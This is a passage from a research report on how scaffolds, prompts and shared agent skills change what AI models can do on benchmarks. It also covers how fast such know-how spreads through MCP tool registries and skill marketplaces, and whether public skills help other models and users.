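A scaffold can also suit one model and not another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Agentless and a scaffold from the software company EPAM ranked in a different order depending on whether they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. More features don't guarantee a better fit either. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to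 100%.

Some studies of scaffolds measure accuracy, and others measure cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3's accuracy differed by only 1.5 points between two scaffolds, but it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. A user with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with Pi.

Chance accounts for some of the largest gaps in small studies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points on a customer-service benchmark. Each of the four scaffolds ran only 15 tasks, so that gap is four tasks. If four equally good scaffolds each had a 50% chance of success on each task, and all the results were independent, the best and worst would still differ by about 27 points on average. Running the same tasks in every scaffold makes the expected chance gap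 smaller, but the difference between the best and worst scores still tends to exaggerate the scaffold's effect.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

A better scaffold might help a stronger model less, because the model can plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes with less help. A forecast from February 2025 allows a rough test of this. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best elicitation, a gap of 33 points.

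*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% with the much more elaborate OpenHands. The survey's scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet span 20 points, from 33.6% to 53.6%. Its scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together span 4.4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

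The range narrowed partly because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise, but the normalized gain also fell, from 30% to 16%. The survey covers fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which would also make their range smaller. Liu and colleagues compared the same two scaffolds on two models and found a similar trend. Out of 500 tasks, EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet.

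On the same benchmark, the gap remains for some strong models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) found that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Starace's GAIA study is weak evidence against the claim that stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Starace had predicted this before running the study, and concluded that the data contradicted it. Among the Claude models, the strongest had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions, but that gap was between ReAct and scaffolds that had different tools. When the tools were the same, the weakest model, Haiku, had by far the largest gap.

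Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds will still matter as models improve. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, they say, but it still has only the information its scaffold provides, so it can't respond to an error that the scaffold leaves out. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. They also cite an automated search for better scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

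Scaffolds can automate repeated attempts, but there is no clear trend in whether newer models gain more from them than older ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) correlated models' release dates with their gains from further attempts on five benchmarks, with two kinds of feedback. Five of the ten correlations were positive and five were negative, and each covered only six models.

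How much a scaffold helps may depend more on how hard the task is for the model than on the model's strength alone. Opus 4.5 gained less than a point from the richer scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Later models came close to the maximum on the revised version of SWE-bench Pro, where most scaffold differences were small. If this pattern is general, stronger models need less help with old tasks, but better scaffolds still let them do more on the hardest ones.

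### One model's best score over time

Most of these studies compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, but release decisions depend on how the best score of one fixed model rises in the months after its release. Gundlach and colleagues found too little data on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to show how scaffolds improve over time. The other evidence comes from a few cases.

The closest evidence comes from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where teams submitted entries with the same model on different dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, which solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. EPAM submitted its scaffold with this model three times, and the entries solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks (39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%). This may be the best example of a team getting more out of one model, but it is the largest such change in the data. Liu and colleagues found four other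 cases of repeated entries with the same scaffold and model, and in those the scores differed by 13 to 41 tasks.

Even in the EPAM example, the model's weights may have changed. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, in June and October 2024, and the leaderboard's labels don't consistently distinguish versions. Fewer than half of the entries have a single usable model label. Liu and colleagues report the EPAM scores without dates, so the scores don't give a monthly rate. Teams also choose when to submit, and may do so mainly after an improvement.

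OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. Contamination can't explain why a model with fixed weights improves later. But the tasks are public, so teams can tune their scaffolds to them, and those gains might not carry over to other software.

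The comparison between 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Pimpale and colleagues. The lower score came from their own scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The higher score was the best public entry known to use the model. They explain that the best scaffolds often use more computation per task and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point gap is therefore between a simple scaffold and a specialized one. It doesn't show how much users learned over time, because a team could have built an equally simple scaffold later.

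A mathematical example avoids several of these problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) appeared in July 2025, the month of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It describes a public procedure for getting proofs from existing models. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. A separate prompt then has the same model check each step and list any errors, and the model revises its solution. This cycle repeats until the solution passes five checks or the procedure stops without an accepted solution.

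With this procedure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six Olympiad problems, for a score of about 85.7%. The outside evaluators at MathArena had scored the same model at 31.6%, even when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best. Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved five problems with the procedure, up from scores of 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times to get a correct solution and had the problems while they worked, so the comparison may favor their method.

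MathArena then tested the procedure on a university mathematics contest held after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the procedure, a normalized gain of 87%. Because outsiders ran the test on new problems, this is strong evidence that a model can do much more than a plain prompt shows. The procedure used only prompts and more computation, with no new weights or tools. Huang and Yang explain that Gemini's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens was too small for a typical Olympiad problem, so each extra step gave the model more room to work. The test compared two methods, however, and doesn't show how fast users improve.

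*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) plots the improvement in modified versions of open-weight models against the number of days since the original model's release. The community seemed to use up most of the helpful approaches in about a month, though Mistral 7B and the first Llama model kept improving for longer, by around 15%. The modifications changed the models' weights, so the study doesn't measure gains from scaffolds. Progress on a model may also slow because people move on to a newer one, even if more improvement is possible.

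### The dispute over unused capability

Researchers disagree about whether current models have a lot of capability that nobody has brought out yet. Those who think they do often point out that users discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and that elicitation methods have improved a great deal since. One person's failure to think of a better method today is weak evidence about what many people will find over several years. Developers also have a strong reason to build the next model instead of studying the last one, and they put more effort into profitable uses such as programming than into messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

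Skeptics reply that developers now do much of this work before release. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, trains it to use abilities that once required a clever prompt. METR's 2024 experiment fits this view, since OpenAI's training added about three times as many points as METR's scaffold. Skeptics also observe that current models often fail because they misunderstand a hard problem, which a scaffold may not fix. And a new model may soon make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that combined many attempts at abstract visual puzzles, but new models soon narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost.

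The two sides partly disagree about what to count. If a model succeeds only with a hundred times the computation, or with detailed instructions that an expert wrote for one task, skeptics may credit much of the success to the extra computation or the expert. That is reasonable if the question is how capable the model is. For a release decision, it matters more whether someone could afford the computation or get the instructions, and shared skills make the instructions easier to get.

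How much a better scaffold adds seems to depend on the task. On software repair, where developers have trained their models heavily, a 100-line scaffold now comes close to the best results, so a more elaborate one adds little. But a public set of prompts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's contest score by 37 points, even though the model already reasoned at length before it answered. This suggests that scaffolds add more when a task calls for something the model doesn't do unprompted, such as checking a long proof several times.

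A measured gap may be small only because few people have looked for more capability. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap in cybersecurity than in software repair, and thought this was probably because far less effort had gone into eliciting cybersecurity skills.

A sharper test of the dispute is whether better elicitation can bring an older model up to the level of a newer one. The best public scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than a year later, scored 76.8% with the 100-line scaffold. Better elicitation therefore closed much of the gap between the two models but left 13 points. It might have closed more if teams had kept working on the older model.

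## How does know-how spread, and how fast?

A good scaffold or skill helps only the people who have it. MathArena could try the Olympiad proof procedure on a new contest because Huang and Yang had posted their code. Many techniques spread in more steps. Someone finds that an approach works, writes it down as a prompt, skill, tool or scaffold, and posts it. Other people then choose it over the alternatives and install it. Developers may then build the technique into their products, or train a later model to use it without being told.

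Calendar access went through most of these stages in under a year. Anthropic released MCP in late November 2024, and an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on December 5. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, reports that Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025 and that OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. People who set up the unofficial server could connect an agent to their calendar about four months before Anthropic offered a simple way to do it, and eight months before OpenAI did. For a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet, the official version of an MCP server came three months after the one on GitHub.

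Stein chose these cases to show that public tools can be an early sign of wider use, so the lead times in these cases may be longer than usual. Still, a delay of several months is long when developers replace their flagship versions every few months. By the time a technique becomes a product feature, most people may be using it with a newer model than its inventor used.

A technique spreads furthest when developers train it into models, as they did with chain-of-thought reasoning. People who have never heard of the technique now benefit from it, but only if they use newer models. Anyone running an older open-weight model still depends on written instructions.

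That written version often changes after its author posts it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied the edit histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 83.1% of successive edits came within a week of each other, while only 6% came more than a month apart. They think authors adjust a skill quickly in response to early feedback and then leave it alone. One author, for instance, added commands to check that an update had taken effect, and another added keywords so that agents would open the skill for more kinds of request.

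A typical skill is probably edited less often than these figures suggest, because Huang and colleagues kept only skills with more than three recorded changes, and the most heavily edited ones account for a disproportionate share of the intervals. Skills are easy to pass on because only 14.6% of those in their data contain scripts, and anyone with a text editor can copy or adapt the written instructions that make up most of the rest.

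### Growth in public MCP tools

Stein, who works at AISI, searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. After a language model removed entries that weren't servers, such as documentation and unrelated code, 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools remained.

The total grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,888 tools in January 2025. Over the same period, monthly downloads of the servers rose 175-fold, from about 80,000 to 14 million.

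A doubling time makes such growth easier to compare. Stein fits monthly downloads with the curve y = A·e^(kt), where A is the starting level, k is the growth rate and t is time in months. Downloads then double every ln 2 / k months, or about 0.69 / k. The first and last figures are enough to estimate k roughly. For downloads, k is ln(175) / 13, or about 0.40 per month, so the doubling time is about 1.7 months. For the total number of tools, k is about 0.28 and the doubling time is about 2.5 months. Fitting the curve to every month, as Stein does, may give somewhat different values.

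The growth was less steady than a doubling time implies. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) counted MCP-related GitHub repositories (projects' shared folders of code) by the month they were created. New repositories peaked at 2,144 in April 2025, stayed between 1,190 and 1,800 a month for the rest of the year, and then climbed to 4,026 in March 2026. Monthly additions didn't quite double in the eleven months between those two peaks. A total that starts near zero can double several times in a year even if monthly additions stay the same, which explains part of the 36-fold growth in tools.

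Fewer new repositories appear in the data after March 2026, but this may not be a real decline, because the newest projects had had little time to gain the followers or contributors that the study's filters select for.

Someone who followed only research papers would have seen some of these uses later than someone who also followed repositories. The median biomedical repository in the study dates from November 15, 2025, and the median biomedical paper from February 25, 2026, a gap of 102 days. In finance, the gap was 23 days. Papers take time to write and publish. Chidambaram and colleagues could compare only these two fields.

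The kind of tool people download has also changed. Stein separates tools that only read or analyze information from action tools, which change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the same research, puts the starting share at 24%. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

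These shares are imprecise because Stein had download figures only for whole servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, someone who downloads it only to read files still adds nine uses of action tools. On npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of the downloads in the study, so the rise of a few popular browser tools could produce much of the shift. Only 36% of all published tools are action tools.

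AI systems now help write many of the servers. Stein looked for explicit traces of AI help in the first month of each project, such as a note naming Claude Code as co-author of a change. The share of new servers with these traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher because code copied from a chat window leaves no trace. But the rise may be smaller than it appears, since programmers who switched from chat windows to coding agents would start to leave traces even if they got no more help than before.

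If AI makes tools easier to write, more people can turn a useful trick into something others can install. Stein points out that AI could also reduce the number of public tools, because an agent that can write reliable tools on demand doesn't need to download other people's.

The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold increase in tools overall, so payment tools seem to have grown along with tools in general.

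### Skills and the OpenClaw boom

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, tracked listings on the marketplace skills.sh, which grew from 2,179 on January 16, 2026, to 40,285 on February 5. That works out to doubling about every five days.

These counts may overstate how fast people wrote skills. Ling and colleagues dated each skill by its first appearance on the marketplace, so skills that already existed elsewhere could arrive in bulk. On January 25 alone, 8,857 appeared. Also, 46.3% of the listings shared a name with at least one other. Some of these may be real variants, but the marketplace probably held far fewer distinct techniques than listings.

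The surge coincided with a sudden rise in the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use skills. Its GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks and a rough sign of interest, rose by 10,543 on January 25 and by 25,432 the next day. Ling and colleagues suggest that this attention encouraged people to publish and try skills. If so, how fast skills spread depended partly on what happened to be popular that week.

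Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, grew from 33,399 listings on March 20 to 65,175 on June 22. They reconstructed the March figure because a later crawl had overwritten most of the original records, but four ways of counting gave growth of about 95%.

The boom had already peaked by then. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March and about 15,000 from April. Between June 22 and July 14, about 4,500 new listings appeared, or roughly 200 a day, compared with about 850 a day in March. About 1,600 old listings disappeared over the same period. At that net growth rate, the registry would take almost a year to double again.

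The top 10% of ClawHub's skill listings received 46.93% of all downloads, and the top 1% received 21.36%. The median listing still had 515 downloads, which is surprisingly high given that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Automated copying may partly explain this, since a program that downloads the whole registry adds to every listing's count.

The kinds of skills people publish most also differ from the kinds they install most. On skills.sh, skills for setting up and running computer systems made up 24% of listings and averaged 114 installs each, while web search skills made up 1.4% and averaged 1,268. Ling and colleagues explain that programming routines are easy to write up and share, while a reliable search skill needs maintenance whenever an outside service changes. Counting new listings can therefore miss the few skills that reach most users.

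### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the MCP ecosystem's size depend heavily on what a study counts. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub for 24 MCP-related terms and found 148,919 unique repositories. After removing projects that were empty, inactive or had no code, they kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes, which left 33,319. Requiring all three criteria would have left only 3,703.

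Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, found 78,302 candidate servers by combining five directories, six package registries and searches of public code. This is about four times Stein's 19,388, partly because they collected their data four months later and from more places. They also haven't yet measured how many of the candidates are servers, while Stein checked each entry with a language model and required a clear description of its tools.

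Counts of skills vary for similar reasons. Huang and colleagues started with 296,051 candidate files and kept 84,200, from 7,776 repositories, after applying their rule about recorded changes and removing duplicates. In July 2026, three months after that collection ended, *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only 56,804 skills. These came from 1,133 repositories, so the count is lower because the search was narrower, not because skills had disappeared. None of these studies counts the skills that companies write for internal use.

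A growth rate calculated from one registry's total in February and another's in July is not very meaningful, because both totals need to come from the same source and follow the same rules.

### Publishing, installing, using and benefiting

Most of the available data cover the publishing of tools, but people may not install a published tool, may install it without using it, or may use it without getting better results.

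Stein's download figures come closest to measuring installation, but they cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They can count a user several times if that person sets up the same server on several new machines. They miss people who run a saved copy, connect to a server over the internet or use a ready-made connector in the Claude app. For example, when Anthropic built calendar access into its app, the figures didn't include the people who used it there. The data therefore become less informative as a technique moves from enthusiasts into ordinary products.

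The download data also come mostly from programmers, since servers for software and IT work account for 90% of downloads. Stein attributes about half of the downloads of servers with action tools to the United States, about 20% to Western Europe and 5% to China. However, these regional figures come from a single registry whose users are mostly in the West.

Configuration files, where developers name the MCP servers their project's agents can use, are another source of evidence about adoption. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 of these server entries in public repositories and matched 5,975 of them to a known server. An entry is better evidence of adoption than a download because it shows that somebody chose the server and set it up. It doesn't show whether an agent ever called the server, and most personal setups never appear in a public repository.

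Data on actual use are rarer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, and that they more than doubled in August alone. Over the whole period, calls doubled about once a month. The foundation promotes MCP, and a multiple of 98 is easier to reach from a small base. OpenAI was also expanding MCP support in ChatGPT at the time, and a single request can lead to several calls, such as to a calendar, an email account and a document store. The number of people using MCP tools probably grew much less than the number of calls.

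New listings on ClawHub had fallen well below their March peak by the summer, while tool calls from ChatGPT were rising quickly. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different products and involve different kinds of know-how. But they show that a slowdown in publishing in one place doesn't mean people have stopped adopting tools elsewhere.

Even after a user installs a skill, the agent may not use it. An agent usually sees only a short description of each installed skill and must decide whether to open the full instructions. Yin and colleagues argue that this works reliably only with fewer than a hundred skills per agent, and that users often don't notice when the agent fails to open one. They have a commercial interest in this argument, because their company offers a different way to deliver skills. The mechanism is still plausible, since agents in the *SkillsBench*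 experiment often failed to open skills that earlier sessions had written.

None of these datasets shows whether people got better results. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* explains that adding tools can even make results worse, because tools that are reasonable on their own can interfere with each other.

| Source | What it counts | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Public MCP tools and monthly server downloads | 177,436 tools and 14 million downloads (February 2026) | Publishing and, for some servers, installing |
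| Chidambaram and colleagues | GitHub repositories connected with MCP | 33,319 (June 2026) | Publishing |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | Candidate MCP servers and configuration entries | 78,302 servers and 9,200 entries (June 2026) | Publishing and setting up |
| Ling and colleagues | Listings and installs on skills.sh | 40,285 listings (February 2026) | Publishing and installing |
| Huang and colleagues | Skills on GitHub with edit histories | 84,200 (April 2026) | Publishing and revising |
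| Xiong and Zhang | Listings and downloads on ClawHub | 65,175 listings (June 2026) | Publishing and downloading |
| Yin and colleagues | Skills in public repositories | 56,804 (July 2026) | Publishing |
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users | 98 times the January level (August 2026) | Using |

### Competing products copy one another

Know-how also spreads when developers copy features from each other, which registries don't record. Barbaste and colleagues observed this by comparing the April 2026 versions of eight coding agents with their July versions.

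In those three months, OpenAI's Codex adopted the exact names that Claude Code uses for its hooks. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point in an agent's work, such as just before it edits a file. Codex also gained an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings, and the open-source agent OpenHands can now read Claude Code's plugins. Features like these make it easier to move a working setup from one product to another, so users don't have to start again when they switch, and a setup that someone shares can reach the users of several products.

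Some techniques have also become product features. Barbaste and colleagues found that developers increasingly control an agent's behavior through settings instead of prompt instructions. Users then get the behavior without finding or copying the right wording.

Two teams can develop similar features without one copying the other. None of the eleven agents in the full study searches code with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. They use simpler methods, such as searching for exact words, and several teams may have found independently that this was good enough. But most of the agents look for skills in a file called SKILL.md. Separate teams are unlikely to have chosen the same file name by chance, so they must have adopted a shared format.

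The study describes how the agents work and doesn't measure how well they perform. A feature that appears in every product may be there because it helps, because users expect it, or because it makes switching easier.

Know-how can also spread by accident. Claude Code's source code was exposed in March 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulating copy. Another study of coding scaffolds had left Claude Code out because Anthropic had not published its source. The copy let Barbaste and colleagues describe details such as Claude Code's 43 tools and how it loads some of them only when needed, and a competitor could have learned the same things.

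The observed copying could have happened without the exposure, however. Users write hooks and plugins themselves, so a rival can learn the names and formats without seeing the source code. A scaffold's source code also doesn't include the model's weights, so anyone running a copy would still need access to a capable model.

### A new standard and a new model

The growth figures for MCP and skills start from the launch of a standard, which gives people a reason to repackage things that already work. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers in which 92% of the tools did little more than pass requests to an existing online service, so many of the 177,436 tools are probably old functions in a new format. They can still let an agent do something it couldn't easily do before, but how quickly they appeared doesn't show how fast people discover new techniques.

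A release decision depends on how long people take, after a particular model comes out, to find and share better ways of using it. The growth figures for MCP and skills don't measure this, because none of them is dated from a model's release. The records from skills.sh, for example, include each skill's name, location, first appearance and number of installs, but not which model its author had in mind.

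A researcher could use the edit histories that Huang and colleagues collected to check whether authors revise their skills more often in the weeks after a major release. The link would be hard to prove, because authors also edit skills when a project, a tool or a file format changes.

*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* still provides the closest evidence, a period of about a month, but that figure applies to modified weights. The timing may be different for prompts, skills and scaffolds.

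A standard also lets new models use what people built for earlier ones. In November 2024, people had to write MCP servers before any model could use them. Now a new model that supports MCP and skills can use tens of thousands of tools and procedures on its first day. There may be almost no delay between the model's release and the use of this existing know-how, and a developer can test the model with it before release. But people can't start looking for techniques that depend on a new model's particular strengths and weaknesses until they have the model.

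## Does a recipe that works for its author work for everyone else?

Other people's recipes don't always help. MathArena succeeded with the Olympiad proof procedure on a model that Huang and Yang had also tested. But most users have a different task, model or scaffold from the author's, and they have to find the recipe first. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much skills help, one under favorable conditions and one under increasingly realistic ones, and their results differ widely.

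### Skills that experts chose

The favorable test is SkillsBench, the source of the pivot-table task. Li and colleagues ran its 87 tasks on 18 pairings of model and scaffold, three times with expert-written skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands scaffold.

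The gains also varied by field. They were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and media production (24.1), and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Cybersecurity gained 18.9 points, although it had only seven tasks. Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in training data. Longer instructions weren't better, since the five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average.

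Unopened files only partly explain why agents' self-written skills lowered scores by 8 to 12 points. In the Claude Code runs, the agent had to write the skill and solve the task in the same trial. On one task, it produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but the trial ended before it had submitted anything. The drop also varied between versions of the experiment. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points.

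In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that the expert-written skills come close to giving away the solutions. One task is to find the days on which river stations recorded floods. Its three skills cover almost every step by explaining how to download the water levels, giving the web address of the official flood thresholds, and supplying code for counting the days.

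Li and colleagues had rules against this. A skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and its author had to write it independently of the benchmark. It couldn't contain a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands. An AI agent and then human reviewers checked each submission for such leaks. The task instructions never mentioned the skills.

Under these rules, few skills are likely to contain literal answers, but a skill can follow all of them and still fit its task unusually well. Reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. The skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, while public skills averaged 6.2. Li and colleagues call their setup an optimistic scenario. The 16.6 points are therefore best understood as the gain from a good skill that suits the task, not from a typical download.

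### Skills from a public pool

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested skills under less favorable conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in one scaffold. They first told the agent to load the expert-written skills, then removed this help in steps. The table shows the pass rates.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
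|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written skills, agent told to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Expert-written skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a pool that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a pool without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude lost the most in choosing which skills to open. When it could choose, it opened all the expert-written skills in 49% of runs, and its pass rate fell by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues then mixed in irrelevant skills, for a total of five per task. Claude opened all the relevant ones in 31% of runs, and its pass rate fell by another 7.7 points, to 43.5%. Kimi lost nothing when it could choose, and it opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude.

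Next, the agents had to find the skills. A single search of the pool using the task description returned 47% of the right skills in the top five results. When Claude could rephrase its searches and inspect the results, this rose to 65.5%. Having to search lowered Claude's pass rate by a further 3.4 points.

In the last step, the right skills weren't in the pool, and the agents had to adapt more general ones. Claude lost only 1.7 points, while Qwen lost 7.0 and Kimi 13.7. Claude had less to lose because it had already missed many of the right skills when they were available. It also mostly ignored the skills it found, opening one in only 16% of runs.

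Kimi and Qwen ended up scoring lower than they had without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but each condition had only 252 runs, so the drops are about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen, and Claude's remaining gain of 3 points is about eight runs. The safer conclusion is that the benefit had nearly disappeared for all three models.

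### Recovering part of the loss

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the benefit by having the agent adapt the skills before the real attempt. The agent read the skills it had found, tried the task, judged its own result without access to the official tests, and wrote new skills based on what had worked. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the expert-written skills were in the pool, but made no real difference when they weren't (38.4% before and 37.9% after). In one case, it lowered Kimi's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%.

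Adaptation worked better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that wasn't designed with skills in mind. Claude solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the pool and 65.5% after adapting them. Kimi improved from 46.6% to 56.2% and Qwen from 44.7% to 49.1%. On one programming task, Claude combined parts of two public skills into a procedure that neither contained. Public skills can therefore help with tasks their authors never saw.

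Part of this improvement may come from the extra attempt, since the agent could write down anything it learned in the first try, whether or not it came from a public skill. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for an agent that practiced first without skills. In another test, *SkillRet* (2026), skills found by search left the success rate on Terminal-Bench about the same but cut costs by 10%.

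A user can also give the agent one public skill instead of letting it choose. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, using the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill. For each task, a language model ranked public skills by relevance, and the researchers told the agent to use the one it received. The top-ranked skill raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 5.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 11.6, compared with 13.0 and 15.9 points for the benchmark's own skills. A third model, Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly worse with the top-ranked public skill than with none. The results for the two stronger models are better than those Liu and colleagues found with a similar-sized pool. The instruction to use the skill may explain part of the difference, since Claude had rarely opened the skills it found.

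### Other models, scaffolds and jobs

The same skill can help one model and hurt another. Cheng and colleagues ran the full benchmark with three models in three scaffolds, and the average gain from skills ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 points. On 37% of tasks, the skills helped some model-scaffold pairings and hurt others. Much of this could be chance, because each pairing had only three runs per condition. If a skill had no effect and every run had a 50% chance of success, the nine pairings would still show at least one gain and one loss about 95% of the time.

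One case is harder to explain by chance. An exam-scheduling task allows any method, but its skills favor integer programming, a demanding mathematical technique. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex scaffold passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills and scaffold. In one run, it switched to a simpler method when the recommended one failed.

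Skills that encode general procedures seem to transfer best. *WikiSkill* (2026) built skills from models' records of earlier attempts. Skills from the small Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0% to 67.5%. But some of the small model's skills were workarounds for its weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to one line, and these held stronger models back. In *Branch2Skill* (2026), skills developed with GPT-5.4 raised two other models' scores by 10.7 to 31.8 points without further changes. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found smaller gains. One spreadsheet skill raised the scores of all six models tested by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while a skill based on a weaker model's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

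These results also qualify the finding that agents write poor skills for themselves. In SkillsBench, the agent had to write its skill without first solving the task, whereas the skills in these later studies came from records of actual attempts. An agent that gets to practice may therefore write much of the guidance that previously required human experience.

Skills can also move between scaffolds. *SkillOpt* (2026) transferred mathematics skills in both directions between Codex and Claude Code, and the score rose by 1.6 points in Claude Code and by 12.8 in Codex. Moving a skill between jobs can be harder, since even a skill for a common file format can include assumptions about what its user needs. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a PDF skill that agents had refined for one professional role lowered results in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

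A model fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold can perform much worse in another. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open-weight models that other teams had fine-tuned for programming. One solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, where its training examples came from, but only 44.2% in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenCode. Another solved 49.7% in OpenHands but only 20.4% in the 100-line mini-swe-agent.

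Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But the original models also started much lower. One of them fell from 29.0% to 8.0% across the same scaffolds, a larger relative drop than from 49.7% to 20.4%. The 8.4% score came from a formatting mismatch that kept OpenCode from reading most of the model's tool calls, which a programmer might be able to fix with a small adapter. In 15 of the 16 combinations tested, the fine-tuned model still beat the model it came from, so much of the training remained useful in other scaffolds.

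### The average user and the skilled user

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that two people with the same model can get very different gains. Someone who lets the agent use whatever it finds may gain about 3 points, while someone who knows which skills fit and tells the agent to load them may gain 20. This is an analogy, because the experiments compared agents under different conditions and didn't observe human users.

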